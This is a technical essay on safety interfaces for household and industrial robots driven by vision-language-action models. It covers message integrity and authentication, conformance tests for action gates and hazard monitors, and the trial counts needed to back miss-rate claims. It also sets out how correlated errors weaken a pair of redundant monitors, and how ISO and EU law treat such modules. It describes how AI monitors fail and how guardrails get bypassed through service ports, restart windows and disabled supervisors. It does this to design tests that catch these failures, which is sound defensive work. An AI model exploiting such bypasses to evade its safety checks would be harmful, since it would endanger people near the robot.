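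ROS 2 doesn't provide all the protections of a black channel protocol. nano-ros's *E2E Safety Protocol* describes the gap for messages sent over Zenoh, an alternative to DDS. Each message includes a sequence number, a timestamp and a sender identifier, but nano-ros's receiver doesn't check them by default. The project has added a checksum and a check of the sequence number, but doesn't yet check the message's age or the sender's identity.

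The extension remains compatible with ordinary ROS 2 by accepting messages without a checksum and marking the checksum as absent. This is convenient during development, but a gate should reject such messages. Otherwise, replacing one program with another that doesn't send checksums could silently remove the protection.

Timing over radio is another weakness. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) reports structural limitations in both DDS and Zenoh, particularly on changing wireless networks with limited resources. Suppliers offer safety-certified versions of DDS, but NVIDIA still lists its own robotics middleware as not ready for safety applications. For now, a common interface could use ordinary ROS 2 messages for plans, explanations and unproven monitors. Distances, stop commands and heartbeats between assured parts should use a safety protocol, which can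 run over ROS 2 as an untrusted network if necessary.

### Authenticating modules

A checksum detects accidental damage but doesn't stop an attacker, who can change a message and recalculate the checksum. For example, someone on the home's Wi-Fi could send the kitchen robot a false "resume" message. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added requirements for cybersecurity and protection against unauthorised access.

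The ROS 2 security design covers authentication, access control and encryption. Each program receives a digital certificate signed by an authority the robot trusts, and a signed file lists what the program may send and receive. An interface could use these permissions to enforce the rules on commands. For example, a monitor could be allowed to send warnings and requests to slow down, but not muting commands. ROS 2 leaves security off by default, so a standard would have to require turning it on.

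Someone also has to issue the certificates and withdraw them when a supplier's key leaks. If a certificate expires while the robot is carrying a pan, the robot should keep its action gate until it has finished in a safe state, and then not restart. Authentication proves only which module sent a message, so a compromised monitor can still send false warnings under its own name.

### Sharing a computer with the model

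A robot maker may run the VLA and the action gate on the same computer to save money and power. If the VLA takes too much processor time or memory, the gate's 10 ms check may come late even though the gate's own program has no fault. Freedom from interference means that a fault or heavy load in one part cannot make another part fail.

The safety processor in NVIDIA's robot computer has its own power, clocks and connections. On the main processor, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into several virtual ones) can separate the AI programs from a real-time operating system for safety functions. Hardware barriers also restrict which parts of memory each program can reach.

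A virtual computer gives weaker protection than a separate processor because programs on the same chip may still compete for memory access, and a power failure stops them all. The action gate and the final stop function should therefore run on a separate safety processor if the robot has one. On a shared processor, the gate needs reserved processor time and memory. Its supplier must declare a worst-case latency that holds with the VLA at full load, and the integrator should confirm it in load tests. A timer outside the shared processor should trigger the stored stop if the gate misses its deadline.

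## Testing conformance and judging what a pass shows

Buyers need a way to check a supplier's promise that its module meets deadlines and fails closed. A conformance suite is a fixed set of tests that shows whether a module or robot follows the interface. Nobody has published a suite for the whole interface, but one developer has drafted tests for the connection just before the motors.

### A draft contract with tests attached

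The draft appeared in 2026 in *Proposal*, a thread on the forum of Open Robotics, where ROS developers discuss their work. It has three parts:

- A machine-readable safety contract sets limits on speed, acceleration and force, distinguishes development from field use, and defines what a stop means.
- A test harness checks that a device enforces the contract. It also sends malformed messages and random data to see whether the device hangs.
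- An evidence pack records the results in a form that other people's software can check.

A longer statement by the same developer, *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, adds that the pack identifies the configuration and software build so that an outsider can rerun the tests. The developer claims only that anyone who says a limit on motor commands works should offer a reproducible test of it, not that this makes robots safe. The contract has no messages about risk, so it could cover the kitchen robot's action gate but not its monitor.

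This is one developer's draft, with a sample evidence pack and a request for funding. The developer wonders whether this layer matters as much as perception or planning. The one person who replied in the thread asked for tests of paths around the gate, of how each component responds to failure, and of timing under load, as well as a comparison run with no stress applied. The suite below includes all four. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists IEEE P2851, a project for a common functional-safety data format that a standard could build on for the evidence packs.

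### Eight tests for the kitchen robot

| Test | What the laboratory does | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message format | Feeds recorded pictures to the monitor and checks every field of its answers | A field is missing or malformed |
| 2. Meaning | Plays scenes with measured positions and known outcomes | The monitor's reading is outside the agreed tolerance |
| 3. Commands | Sends all seven commands while the robot drives, pours and holds a pan | The robot doesn't reach its declared safe state in the declared time and space, or lets a module lift a restriction without permission |
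| 4. Timing under load | Runs the VLA at full load on a busy network | The gate misses a deadline and the stored stop doesn't start |
| 5. Fault injection | Freezes the camera picture, shifts a clock by 0.3 s, unplugs the scanner | The robot responds differently from its declaration |
| 6. Paths around the gate | Sets the gate's speed limit to zero, then sends motion commands from every other program and port | Anything moves |
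| 7. Supervisor off | Stops the gate on the real robot, and replaces it in simulation with a program that passes everything on | The real robot keeps moving, or the simulated one still passes the gate's tests |
| 8. Baseline | Repeats the runs without faults or extra load | The report gives no violation rate for these runs |

The test of meaning has to distinguish a monitor whose "risk" is a contact probability from one whose "risk" measures how unfamiliar the scene is. Two recordings are enough, one of a robot about to drive into somebody in an ordinary kitchen and one of a kitchen that is empty except for a hundred party balloons. A contact probability should be higher in the first recording, and a measure of unfamiliarity should be higher in the second. The laboratory can find errors in coordinate frames by turning the robot 90° and repeating a scene that includes a child, since the keep-out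 region should stay on the child. Checking calibration takes many more scenes, because the number of contacts varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated monitor rates 400 scenes at 0.2, the number that end in contact will usually lie between 64 and 96.

The draft's evidence packs report response times at the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles. These are too coarse for a gate that checks the robot 100 times a second, because a gate that is on time in 99% of checks is late once a second on average. The laboratory should report every missed deadline and what the robot did next. It should also test at the message rate the robot uses because, as the reply in the forum points out, a limit that holds at 10 Hz may fail at 200 Hz.

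The person who replied says most real failures come from a route around the guardrail rather than a weakness in it. On the kitchen robot, that route could be a service port, the remote operator's app or the few seconds after a restart when the motors are on and the guardrail isn't. Kim and colleagues' requirement that nothing can bypass the guardrail is testable only if the robot's maker lists every program and device that can reach the motors. The laboratory should also look for any that the list leaves out.

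The test with the supervisor switched off needs to be run both on the real robot and in simulation. A robot that fails closed stands still without its supervisor, so the test on the real robot only confirms that the motors stop. The simulated version lets every command through, which shows whether the scenes were hard enough to need a supervisor. If the robot still keeps its distance, passing those scenes is no evidence that the supervisor works. The laboratory should count completed tasks and unnecessary stops as well as violations, because a robot can avoid violations by standing still. The draft's developer worries that nuisance stops would tempt people to bypass the supervisor.

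A baseline measured on a quiet network also helps the laboratory avoid blaming network delays for failures that have another cause. If the robot comes too close to someone in 30 of 1,000 runs on a busy network and 28 of 1,000 on a quiet one, the busy network probably causes few of those failures.

Simulation makes many of these tests cheaper and safer, and it lets the laboratory combine faults that would be hard to produce together on a real robot. But the simulator needs testing too. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains how. The laboratory should check that the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, has correct code and matches real measurements. For example, the simulator must model steam on the camera lens to show how the monitor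 handles it.

### How a robot can pass and still be unsafe

Suppose the kitchen robot and its monitor pass all eight tests. Someone asks the robot to clear the worktop, and it plans to put a soft toy on the still-hot stove. The monitor identifies both objects, gives their positions to the centimetre and sends "no hazard" in a valid message after 1.4 s. The decision gate approves the plan, and the toy catches fire. Every module followed the interface, but the monitor failed to detect the hazard.

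In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models on pairs of safe and unsafe inputs that differ only in one word of the request or one small part of the picture. For the picture pairs, they also asked a separate question to check whether the model had noticed the change. Most failures happened after the model had seen the hazard. A conformance test that checks only objects and positions would not catch these failures.

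The laboratory can add toys and stoves to its test scenes, but it can't cover every dangerous combination, and the result may not hold in another kitchen. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for VLAs, all the representative models became steadily less safe as the layout of the scene changed more. Poor images also made them less safe, sometimes well before their overall scores fell sharply. Rewording an instruction had little effect unless the new wording was ambiguous or hostile. A laboratory with a limited budget should therefore prioritize varying the furniture and lighting over testing clear, harmless rewordings, and the certificate should list the conditions tested.

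A safe robot can also fail the suite. A slow vacuum cleaner with a soft bumper may be harmless but fail because it reports distances in centimetres where the interface requires metres. Conformance mainly rules out accidents in which modules misread each other's messages or fail to act on them. A robot that passes still needs a safety assessment and any conformity assessment the law requires.

### How many trials a claim needs

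To show that a monitor misses fewer than one hazard in 1,000, a supplier has to test it on far more than 1,000 hazards. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* is 0.001, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The number of trials needed is roughly 3/*p*, here 3,000, if the monitor misses no hazards. Supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 trials with one miss and 6,300 with two. The supplier has to fix the number of trials in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes it easier for a poor monitor to pass.

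Even a good monitor that misses only one hazard in 10,000 has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 3,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent, which recordings from the same kitchen are not. Suppose the supplier records 100 clips in each of 30 kitchens, and results within a kitchen have a correlation of 0.1. Each kitchen's clips then carry about as much information as

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9

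independent ones. The whole set of 3,000 is worth about 275, and a test without any misses supports only a miss rate below about 1.1%.

These figures also assume that the test scenes resemble real use. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. This is sensible for finding failures, but the overall miss rate is then no longer the rate to expect in an ordinary kitchen, so the supplier should report the miss rate separately for each kind of hazard.

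Performance levels are much harder to show by testing because they are defined by the rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets its criteria for these levels by class of robot. PL d, the second-highest level, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the same calculation, a supplier would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show this, which is 342 years for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots could accumulate those hours in about four months of continuous operation, but every relevant software update would restart the count.

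### What design evidence supplies instead

Makers of conventional safety devices avoid most of this testing by basing their claim on the design. Ding and colleagues list what a performance level is based on: how much redundancy the architecture has (its category), how long a channel runs on average before it fails dangerously, what share of dangerous failures the diagnostics detect, how well the design resists common-cause failures, and the resulting probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

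A simplified example shows how much testing this saves. Suppose a relay that cuts power to the robot's motors can stick, and a self-test can detect this in time to stop the robot another way. An engineer runs 1,000 relays for 300 hours each without a failure, which supports a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours. The engineer then makes relays stick in 300 different trials, and the self-test detects every case, which supports a detection rate of at least 99%. Together, these results suggest less than one undetected failure in 10 million hours. Testing that claim directly on the same 1,000 relays would take about 3.4 years instead of about two weeks. The calculation assumes that the relays don't wear out and that the engineer's faults resemble real ones.

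A foundation model's mistakes don't fit this method. A monitor can fail to detect a glass lid even when its hardware works, so a hardware self-test won't reveal the problem, and the monitor may miss the lid again. TR 5469 adds that engineers can't verify a model's protections one at a time, because training data added to reduce one risk can change how the model handles others. They also can't rely on many of the usual software tests, since the structure of a trained network doesn't follow the structure of the problem.

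Redundant hardware solves only part of this problem. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn written safety rules into executable checks and run perception, computation and control in parallel on two sets of inexpensive hardware. They fairly describe their prototype as a "path toward" Category 3 and PL d. A second computer helps when a chip fails, but if both run the same model on the same picture, they will probably miss the same person.

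### When two monitors miss the same hazard

A robot maker might hope to get a very low miss rate by combining two monitors from different suppliers. If each misses 1% of hazards independently, both miss the same hazard in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, the joint rate is

0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.11%

or about 11 times as high. The shared cause might be steam that hides a child's hand, or training data in which nobody ever left a toy on a stove.

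Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between the errors, the joint error rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In a test of 15 open-weight language models, pairs of models judged the same statements. With one method of reading the models' internal states, this correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies the formula to two monitors that each miss 1% of hazards.

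| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.26 | 0.27% |
| 0.36 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.26, the second monitor catches 73% of the hazards the first one misses, instead of 99%. The correlations come from language models that judged text and were wrong far more than 1% of the time, so they are only a rough guide to monitors in a kitchen.

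In the experiments, choosing models from different families hardly reduced shared errors. With the same reading method, both models accepted a false statement in 9.8% of cases when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family. This advice may not carry over to very accurate monitors, because independence matters more as monitors improve. At an error rate of 30%, most joint errors would happen even if the models were independent. At 1%, with a correlation of 0.26, about 96% of joint errors come from the correlation.

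Better models may also be less independent of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public statement linked them. A buyer who compared only the suppliers' names and declared training histories would have thought the two models were independent.

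Vision-language models, which are closer to what a robot uses, show the same problem. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 of them from eight families had only as much diversity as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also found that many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three medical models were unanimous.

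Buyers can screen for similar models before they run expensive tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses only the outputs of 38 models to estimate how similarly they produce text, and these estimates predicted which models failed together. Gorbett and colleagues check for shared errors without human labels by giving two models a pair of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On a robot, the statements could be about whether the child is within 1.0 m of the pan. The check finds only contradictions, so two monitors that both consistently place the child too far away would pass.

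To support a claim that two monitors both miss fewer than 0.01% of hazardous scenes, a conformance laboratory has to run them on about 30,000 independent hazardous scenes without finding one that both miss. A single monitor would need the same number of scenes to support the same miss rate. A second monitor can make the robot safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove the claim unless the supplier has strong evidence from another source that the two monitors fail independently.

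### PL and SIL for learned parts

A performance level or safety integrity level applies to a whole safety function, for example from the scanner that detects a person to the brakes that stop the robot. Using AI in that function doesn't lower the level it needs. TR 5469 instead helps designers work out whether they can show that a learned part meets it. The report sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. The examples here apply its levels to the kitchen robot:

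| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The robot relies on the monitor to stop the arm |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network checks the scanner for dirt and informs a technician |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions by the resulting function | A model generates test scenes |
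| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The monitor can only ask for more caution |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A model chooses the music |

The VLA belongs in level C even when a conventional gate limits all its actions, because its behaviour determines how often the gate has to intervene.

TR 5469 also has three classes of technology. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, they leave gaps that additional methods can fill. For Class III, the report identifies no suitable set of methods at any level from A1 to C. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. A small network that does one job, such as finding legs in laser scans, might qualify for Class II. A general vision-language model is much harder to place in that class, since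 the monitor's supplier often doesn't know what data the model was trained on. The kitchen monitor's safety entry therefore stays at "none claimed".

The classification is an example in a technical report, which sets no requirements. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. The action gate is a conventional safety function around an AI system, the VLA. Designers will have to use the specification together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI reports that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

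The series was still a draft in autumn 2026, so a supplier that advertised conformity to TS 22440 at that time could only have meant conformity to a draft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, finished its comment period as a committee draft on 11 April. In *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard*, which announced a June webinar by a voting member of the group, Reynolds & Moore warned that the content might change. According to MassRobotics' *Understanding ISO/IEC TS 22440*, a course that Reynolds & Moore scheduled for mid-October also relied on the latest draft.

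The draft's final wording is uncertain, but its direction is clearer. IET's *Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment*, a report from a 2026 robotics forum, describes a life cycle of fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment and monitoring. Developers would have to give confidence levels, use representative data and watch for declining performance after deployment. Suppliers that already record their test scenes, model versions and joint misses should find these requirements easier to meet.

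The experts have also discussed uses of AI that reduce risk by less than SIL 1, the lowest level. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and takes part in the work, notes that some people would regulate these uses only lightly. He still wants developers to manage requirements and configurations and to provide solid proof that the concept works. He expects that anyone who used AI for safety today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that one day he might have to explain why he left AI out when it could have prevented an accident. The kitchen monitor's supplier can prepare for both questions by recording hazards the monitor caught that the conventional gate would have let through.

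## Choosing the standards body and fitting the law

In the European Union (EU), a manufacturer that follows certain standards may presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. Other standards don't have this effect, however good they are. Whether a common interface could have it depends on who publishes it and how it fits with existing machine safety standards.

### General, cross-machine and machine-specific standards

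Machine safety standards come in three types. Type A covers general principles for all machines, and its central document is ISO 12100, on risk assessment. Type B covers one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 m/s walking speed, is an example. Type C covers one kind of machine, such as industrial robots.

A type B standard is seldom enough on its own to show that a machine complies with the law. According to the UK government's *Machinery notice* (2026), such a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if a type C standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that the type B solution is adequate for the machine. The British system the notice describes is close to the EU's.

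An interface for safety modules would fit best as a type B standard, because the same stop command or heartbeat can serve a factory arm and a kitchen robot. Each type C standard could refer to the interface and include a profile that fixes options for its own robots, such as the permitted safe states or how fast people nearby are assumed to move. Where no type C standard refers to the interface, the robot's maker would have to give reasons in the risk assessment for using it.

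Safety committees may be reluctant to specify message formats, though. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in ISO's work on balancing robots, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical path. An interface standard can't leave the format open, because two modules have to use the same one. A sensible division would put the rules on authority and failure, such as who may lift a restriction and what happens when messages stop, into a type B safety standard. The formats could go into a companion document, perhaps a new part of the ISO 22166 series on modular robots.

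### Where the ISO documents stand

ISO's robotics committee has four documents that matter here:

| Document | Robots covered | Type | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their applications | C | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | C | Final draft, in the approval phase in June 2026 |
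| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced | C | Committee draft, under consultation in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | B | Second working draft, comment period closed by June 2026 |

None of the four scopes mentions an interface between safety modules.

The only confirmed step since June came on 7 September, when *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the European edition of ISO 10218 to the list of standards that give a presumption of conformity. The benefit is short-lived, because the list belongs to the old Machinery Directive and the European Commission repeals it on 20 January 2027. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), the Commission told its machinery experts in April that a first list under the new law was a priority. Makers can keep using ISO 10218 after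 January, but it gives them no presumption of conformity under the new law until the Commission lists it again.

The revised ISO 13482 may also have been published or be close to publication. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", but ISO has not confirmed this, so anyone who plans to rely on the new edition should check ISO's catalogue first.

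The draft of ISO 25785-1, which covers balancing robots, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It therefore does not cover humanoids in shops or homes, and ISO refers makers of such robots to standards like ISO 13482. DIN, the German standards institute, already lists a European version of ISO 25785-1 as a project. The planned second part of the standard will cover integrating balancing robots into applications, where an integrator would need rules on combining safety modules.

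ISO 25874 looks like the natural place for a shared interface, but its draft scope excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218 and service robots covered by ISO 13482. If the final version keeps this exclusion, an interface in ISO 25874 would not apply to an ordinary factory arm or to the kitchen robot unless their own standards referred to it. A separate type B standard would avoid this problem.

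The stage of each document also limits what can still change. At least 75% of the ISO members who vote must approve a draft international standard, and members then confirm the final draft under the same rule (ISO, 2026). It is too late to add an interface to the second edition of ISO 13482. ISO 25874 is still a working draft, so experts can propose adding an interface to it, or at least a reference to one.

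### Five routes to a published standard

| Route | Speed | Who can take part | Access to the text | Legal weight in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Slow, often three to five years | Experts from national standards bodies | Usually paid | Strong, once Europe adopts the standard and the Commission lists it |
| IEEE | Often faster, without votes by countries | Individuals or companies, depending on the project | Usually paid | None by itself |
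| ASTM | Often faster, without votes by countries | Paying members from any country | Usually paid | None by itself, but possible through a joint standard with ISO |
| Industry consortium | Fast if the members agree | Member companies | Often free | None by itself |
| Open-source specification, submitted later | Fast at first, then as slow as the body that adopts it | Anyone | Free before submission | None until adoption and listing |

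The revision of ISO 13482 shows how slow the ISO route can be. ISO began it in November 2021 and had not published it by June 2026. Novanta reports a three-year timeline for ISO 25785-1, from July 2025 to mid-2028. By then, developers may have replaced their robots' foundation models several times. An interface standard can remain usable through these changes if it specifies the messages but not the models, but a list of hazards or model types would soon be out of date.

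A robotics company can afford to buy ISO 10218-1, which Estonia's standards body sells for €302.80 in the ISO (2025) edition and €39.68 in its own edition of the same text, EVS (2025). But open-source developers can't copy a paid text into public documentation or expect every volunteer to buy it. A free specification of the formats, with free tests, would let them build compatible modules.

Legal weight is the strongest argument for ISO and IEC. According to NSAI, Ireland's standards body, Europe usually adopts the ISO standard for robots, and the member states then adopt the European version. ASTM can also get a standard onto the Commission's list by publishing it jointly with ISO. The Commission's September decision includes one such standard, on machines that print metal parts with a laser. ASTM could try this with its run-time assurance standard, but it wrote that standard for aircraft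 and would have to adapt it.

The standards bodies could also divide the work. In September 2025, a study group of more than 60 people at the engineering association IEEE published its findings on humanoids. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, suggest that ASTM should lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. They warn that separate efforts could produce fragmented or conflicting requirements. Under their proposed division, none of the three bodies would be responsible for the interface, which needs conformance tests, metrics for a monitor's accuracy and safety thresholds that a gate must enforce.

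The group's report is not a standard. Aaron Prather, who led the group, expected the resulting standards to take another 18 to 36 months (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*), which would put them between March 2027 and September 2028. The early date looks optimistic, since ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft in June.

China may move sooner. In August 2026, its industry ministry proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028 and having more than 200 companies promote and implement them. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026), the draft guideline lists interfaces, terminology and testing among the urgent needs. Comments closed on 23 September. "Interfaces" could refer to battery connectors or safety messages, among other things, so it isn't yet clear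 that China will standardise the connections between safety modules. But the ministry counts more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half the world's total. If their makers adopt one message format, suppliers elsewhere will have a reason to support it whatever ISO decides.

The best route is probably to start with an open specification and submit it to ISO once it works. Two or three robot makers and a testing laboratory could build the connection from motor commands to the action gate, publish their conformance tests and correct the mistakes they find. ISO would then receive a text that people have already used. OPC UA, the industrial data standard behind one of the safety protocols for untrusted networks, similarly began in a consortium and later became the IEC 62541 series.

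This route has two risks. The founding companies may design the interface around their own products, so the project needs a rule that lets competitors propose and vote on changes. An open project may also release a new version every month, but the Commission lists standards by edition. The project should freeze the edition it submits and keep experiments in a separate branch.

### What the EU counts as a safety component

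The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027. Products placed on the market under the directive before that date may stay on sale. The Regulation covers robots, as machinery, and safety components sold on their own.

A safety component can be a physical device or software. It has to meet four conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
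- Someone places it on the market independently of the machine.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people.
- The machine could work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place.

An action gate that a supplier sells for other makers' robots fits this definition well, because the robot can move without the gate and people are in danger if the gate fails.

The kitchen monitor is a harder case. Its supplier claims no performance level, but the legal test is what the supplier designed or intended it to do. If the supplier advertises that the monitor prevents burns, it will struggle to argue that the monitor has no safety function. That argument is stronger if the monitor is sold as a kitchen assistant that also comments on hot pans, but then the robot's maker has no certified safety component to rely on.

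Safety components face a stricter assessment if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions. Their makers can't assess them alone and need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess such products. If a robot's maker builds such a system into its own machine, the notified body has to assess that system but not the whole robot.

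The EU Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A monitor that keeps learning after it is sold clearly qualifies, but one that its developer trained once and then froze may not. A cautious supplier of a frozen monitor would ask a notified body before choosing the easier procedure.

Devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, and logic units that ensure safety functions are in a less strict category. A conventional action gate would probably count as a logic unit. Its maker may assess it without a notified body only if the maker applies Commission-listed harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. An interface standard covers only some of those requirements, so applying it alone would not be enough to avoid using a notified body.

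The Commission can also write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. At present it may do so only if the European standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something that doesn't comply with the request, and if no suitable standard is expected soon. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) concerns a further amendment on common specifications, so anyone planning to rely on them should check the current conditions.

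The Regulation may not cover some home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A manufacturer might claim this exclusion for a robot made for private kitchens, but could not claim it for the same robot made for restaurants.

### What the Regulation requires of the interface

Several of the Regulation's health and safety requirements directly affect interfaces. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation, so a robot maker that offers a socket for safety modules has to consider what a faulty or hostile module could do through it. The machine must also be able to identify, at any time, the software it needs for safe operation, and to collect evidence when somebody changes that software.

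If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must also not cause actions beyond its "defined task and movement space", which will be difficult for robots that accept any instruction. An action gate can enforce the movement space with limits on distance and speed. The task space is harder to define when a customer can ask the robot for anything. A decision gate with an explicit list of permitted skills and objects would be one way to show a boundary, but the gate has nothing to check if the VLA produces no plan.

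The interface also needs a common log. Machines have to keep a record of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems with software-based safety functions, the maker has to make it possible to record data on safety decisions and keep it for one year. If a monitor, a gate and a robot from three companies use different clocks and event names, investigators may not be able to work out why the robot moved.

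### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

A learned safety module could have fallen under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, largely ends this overlap. It moves machinery to the part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly, including the rule that determines which systems are high-risk.

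The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for such systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may gain a presumption of conformity by following the AI Act's harmonised standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under each law.

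Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can die when AI that protects them fails. The objection has some force, since the level of protection now depends on texts the Commission has not yet written. But the change does not by itself delay protection. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028, and the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements apply in the meantime.

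The two laws still define a safety component differently. Under the AI Act, a component counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. It doesn't have to be sold separately, as it does under the Machinery Regulation. A monitor that a robot's maker develops for its own robot can therefore qualify under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

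For module suppliers, it may matter more that the Commission need not carry over one of the AI Act's duties to machinery. That duty requires companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide. A supplier that builds its monitor on another company's vision-language model should therefore secure the training lineage, notice of updates and access for testing in its contract. The module description can serve as a checklist for that contract.

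### Who is responsible for a separately sold module

Under EU law, the manufacturer is the person or company that must assess the product, keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, sign the declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. For modular robots, several companies can have this role at once, each for a different product.

| Situation | Who counts as manufacturer |
|---|---|
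| A supplier sells an action gate under its own name as a safety component | The supplier, for the gate |
| A robot maker builds that gate into its robot and sells the robot | The robot maker for the robot, the supplier still for the gate |
| A dealer sells the gate under the dealer's own brand | The dealer, for the gate |
| A company builds a robot and uses it in its own factory | That company |
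| An integrator substantially modifies a robot in a restaurant | The integrator, for the modified robot |
| A family substantially modifies its own robot for its own use | Nobody new, because the law exempts non-professional users |

A CE marking on the gate doesn't cover the robot. The supplier has shown only that the gate meets the requirements under the conditions in its instructions, and the robot's maker still has to show that the gate stops this robot in time. If the supplier does not place its monitor on the market as a safety component, the robot's maker must demonstrate safety without relying on the monitor's declaration.

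Industrial robots add a step because ISO (2025) treats the robot covered by ISO 10218-1 as an incomplete machine, which can't do anything useful without a gripper or task. The maker of this partly completed machinery supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The integrator who turns it into a working application becomes the manufacturer of the complete machine and is responsible for how its safety modules work together.

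Changes after the sale are the hardest cases. The European Union's definition of a substantial modification includes purely digital changes. A modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

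Suppose an integrator reconfigures the kitchen robot's action gate to let the robot drive at 1.2 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s, which doubles its stopping distance from 0.24 m to 0.48 m. If the robot's maker planned for this speed and assessed it, the change is not a substantial modification. If the maker did not, and the robot now needs a second laser scanner wired into its safety controls, the change is a substantial modification and the integrator becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot. If the maker did not plan for the speed but the added risk is too small to require a new protective measure, the change is not a substantial modification, even though people near the robot are less safe than before.

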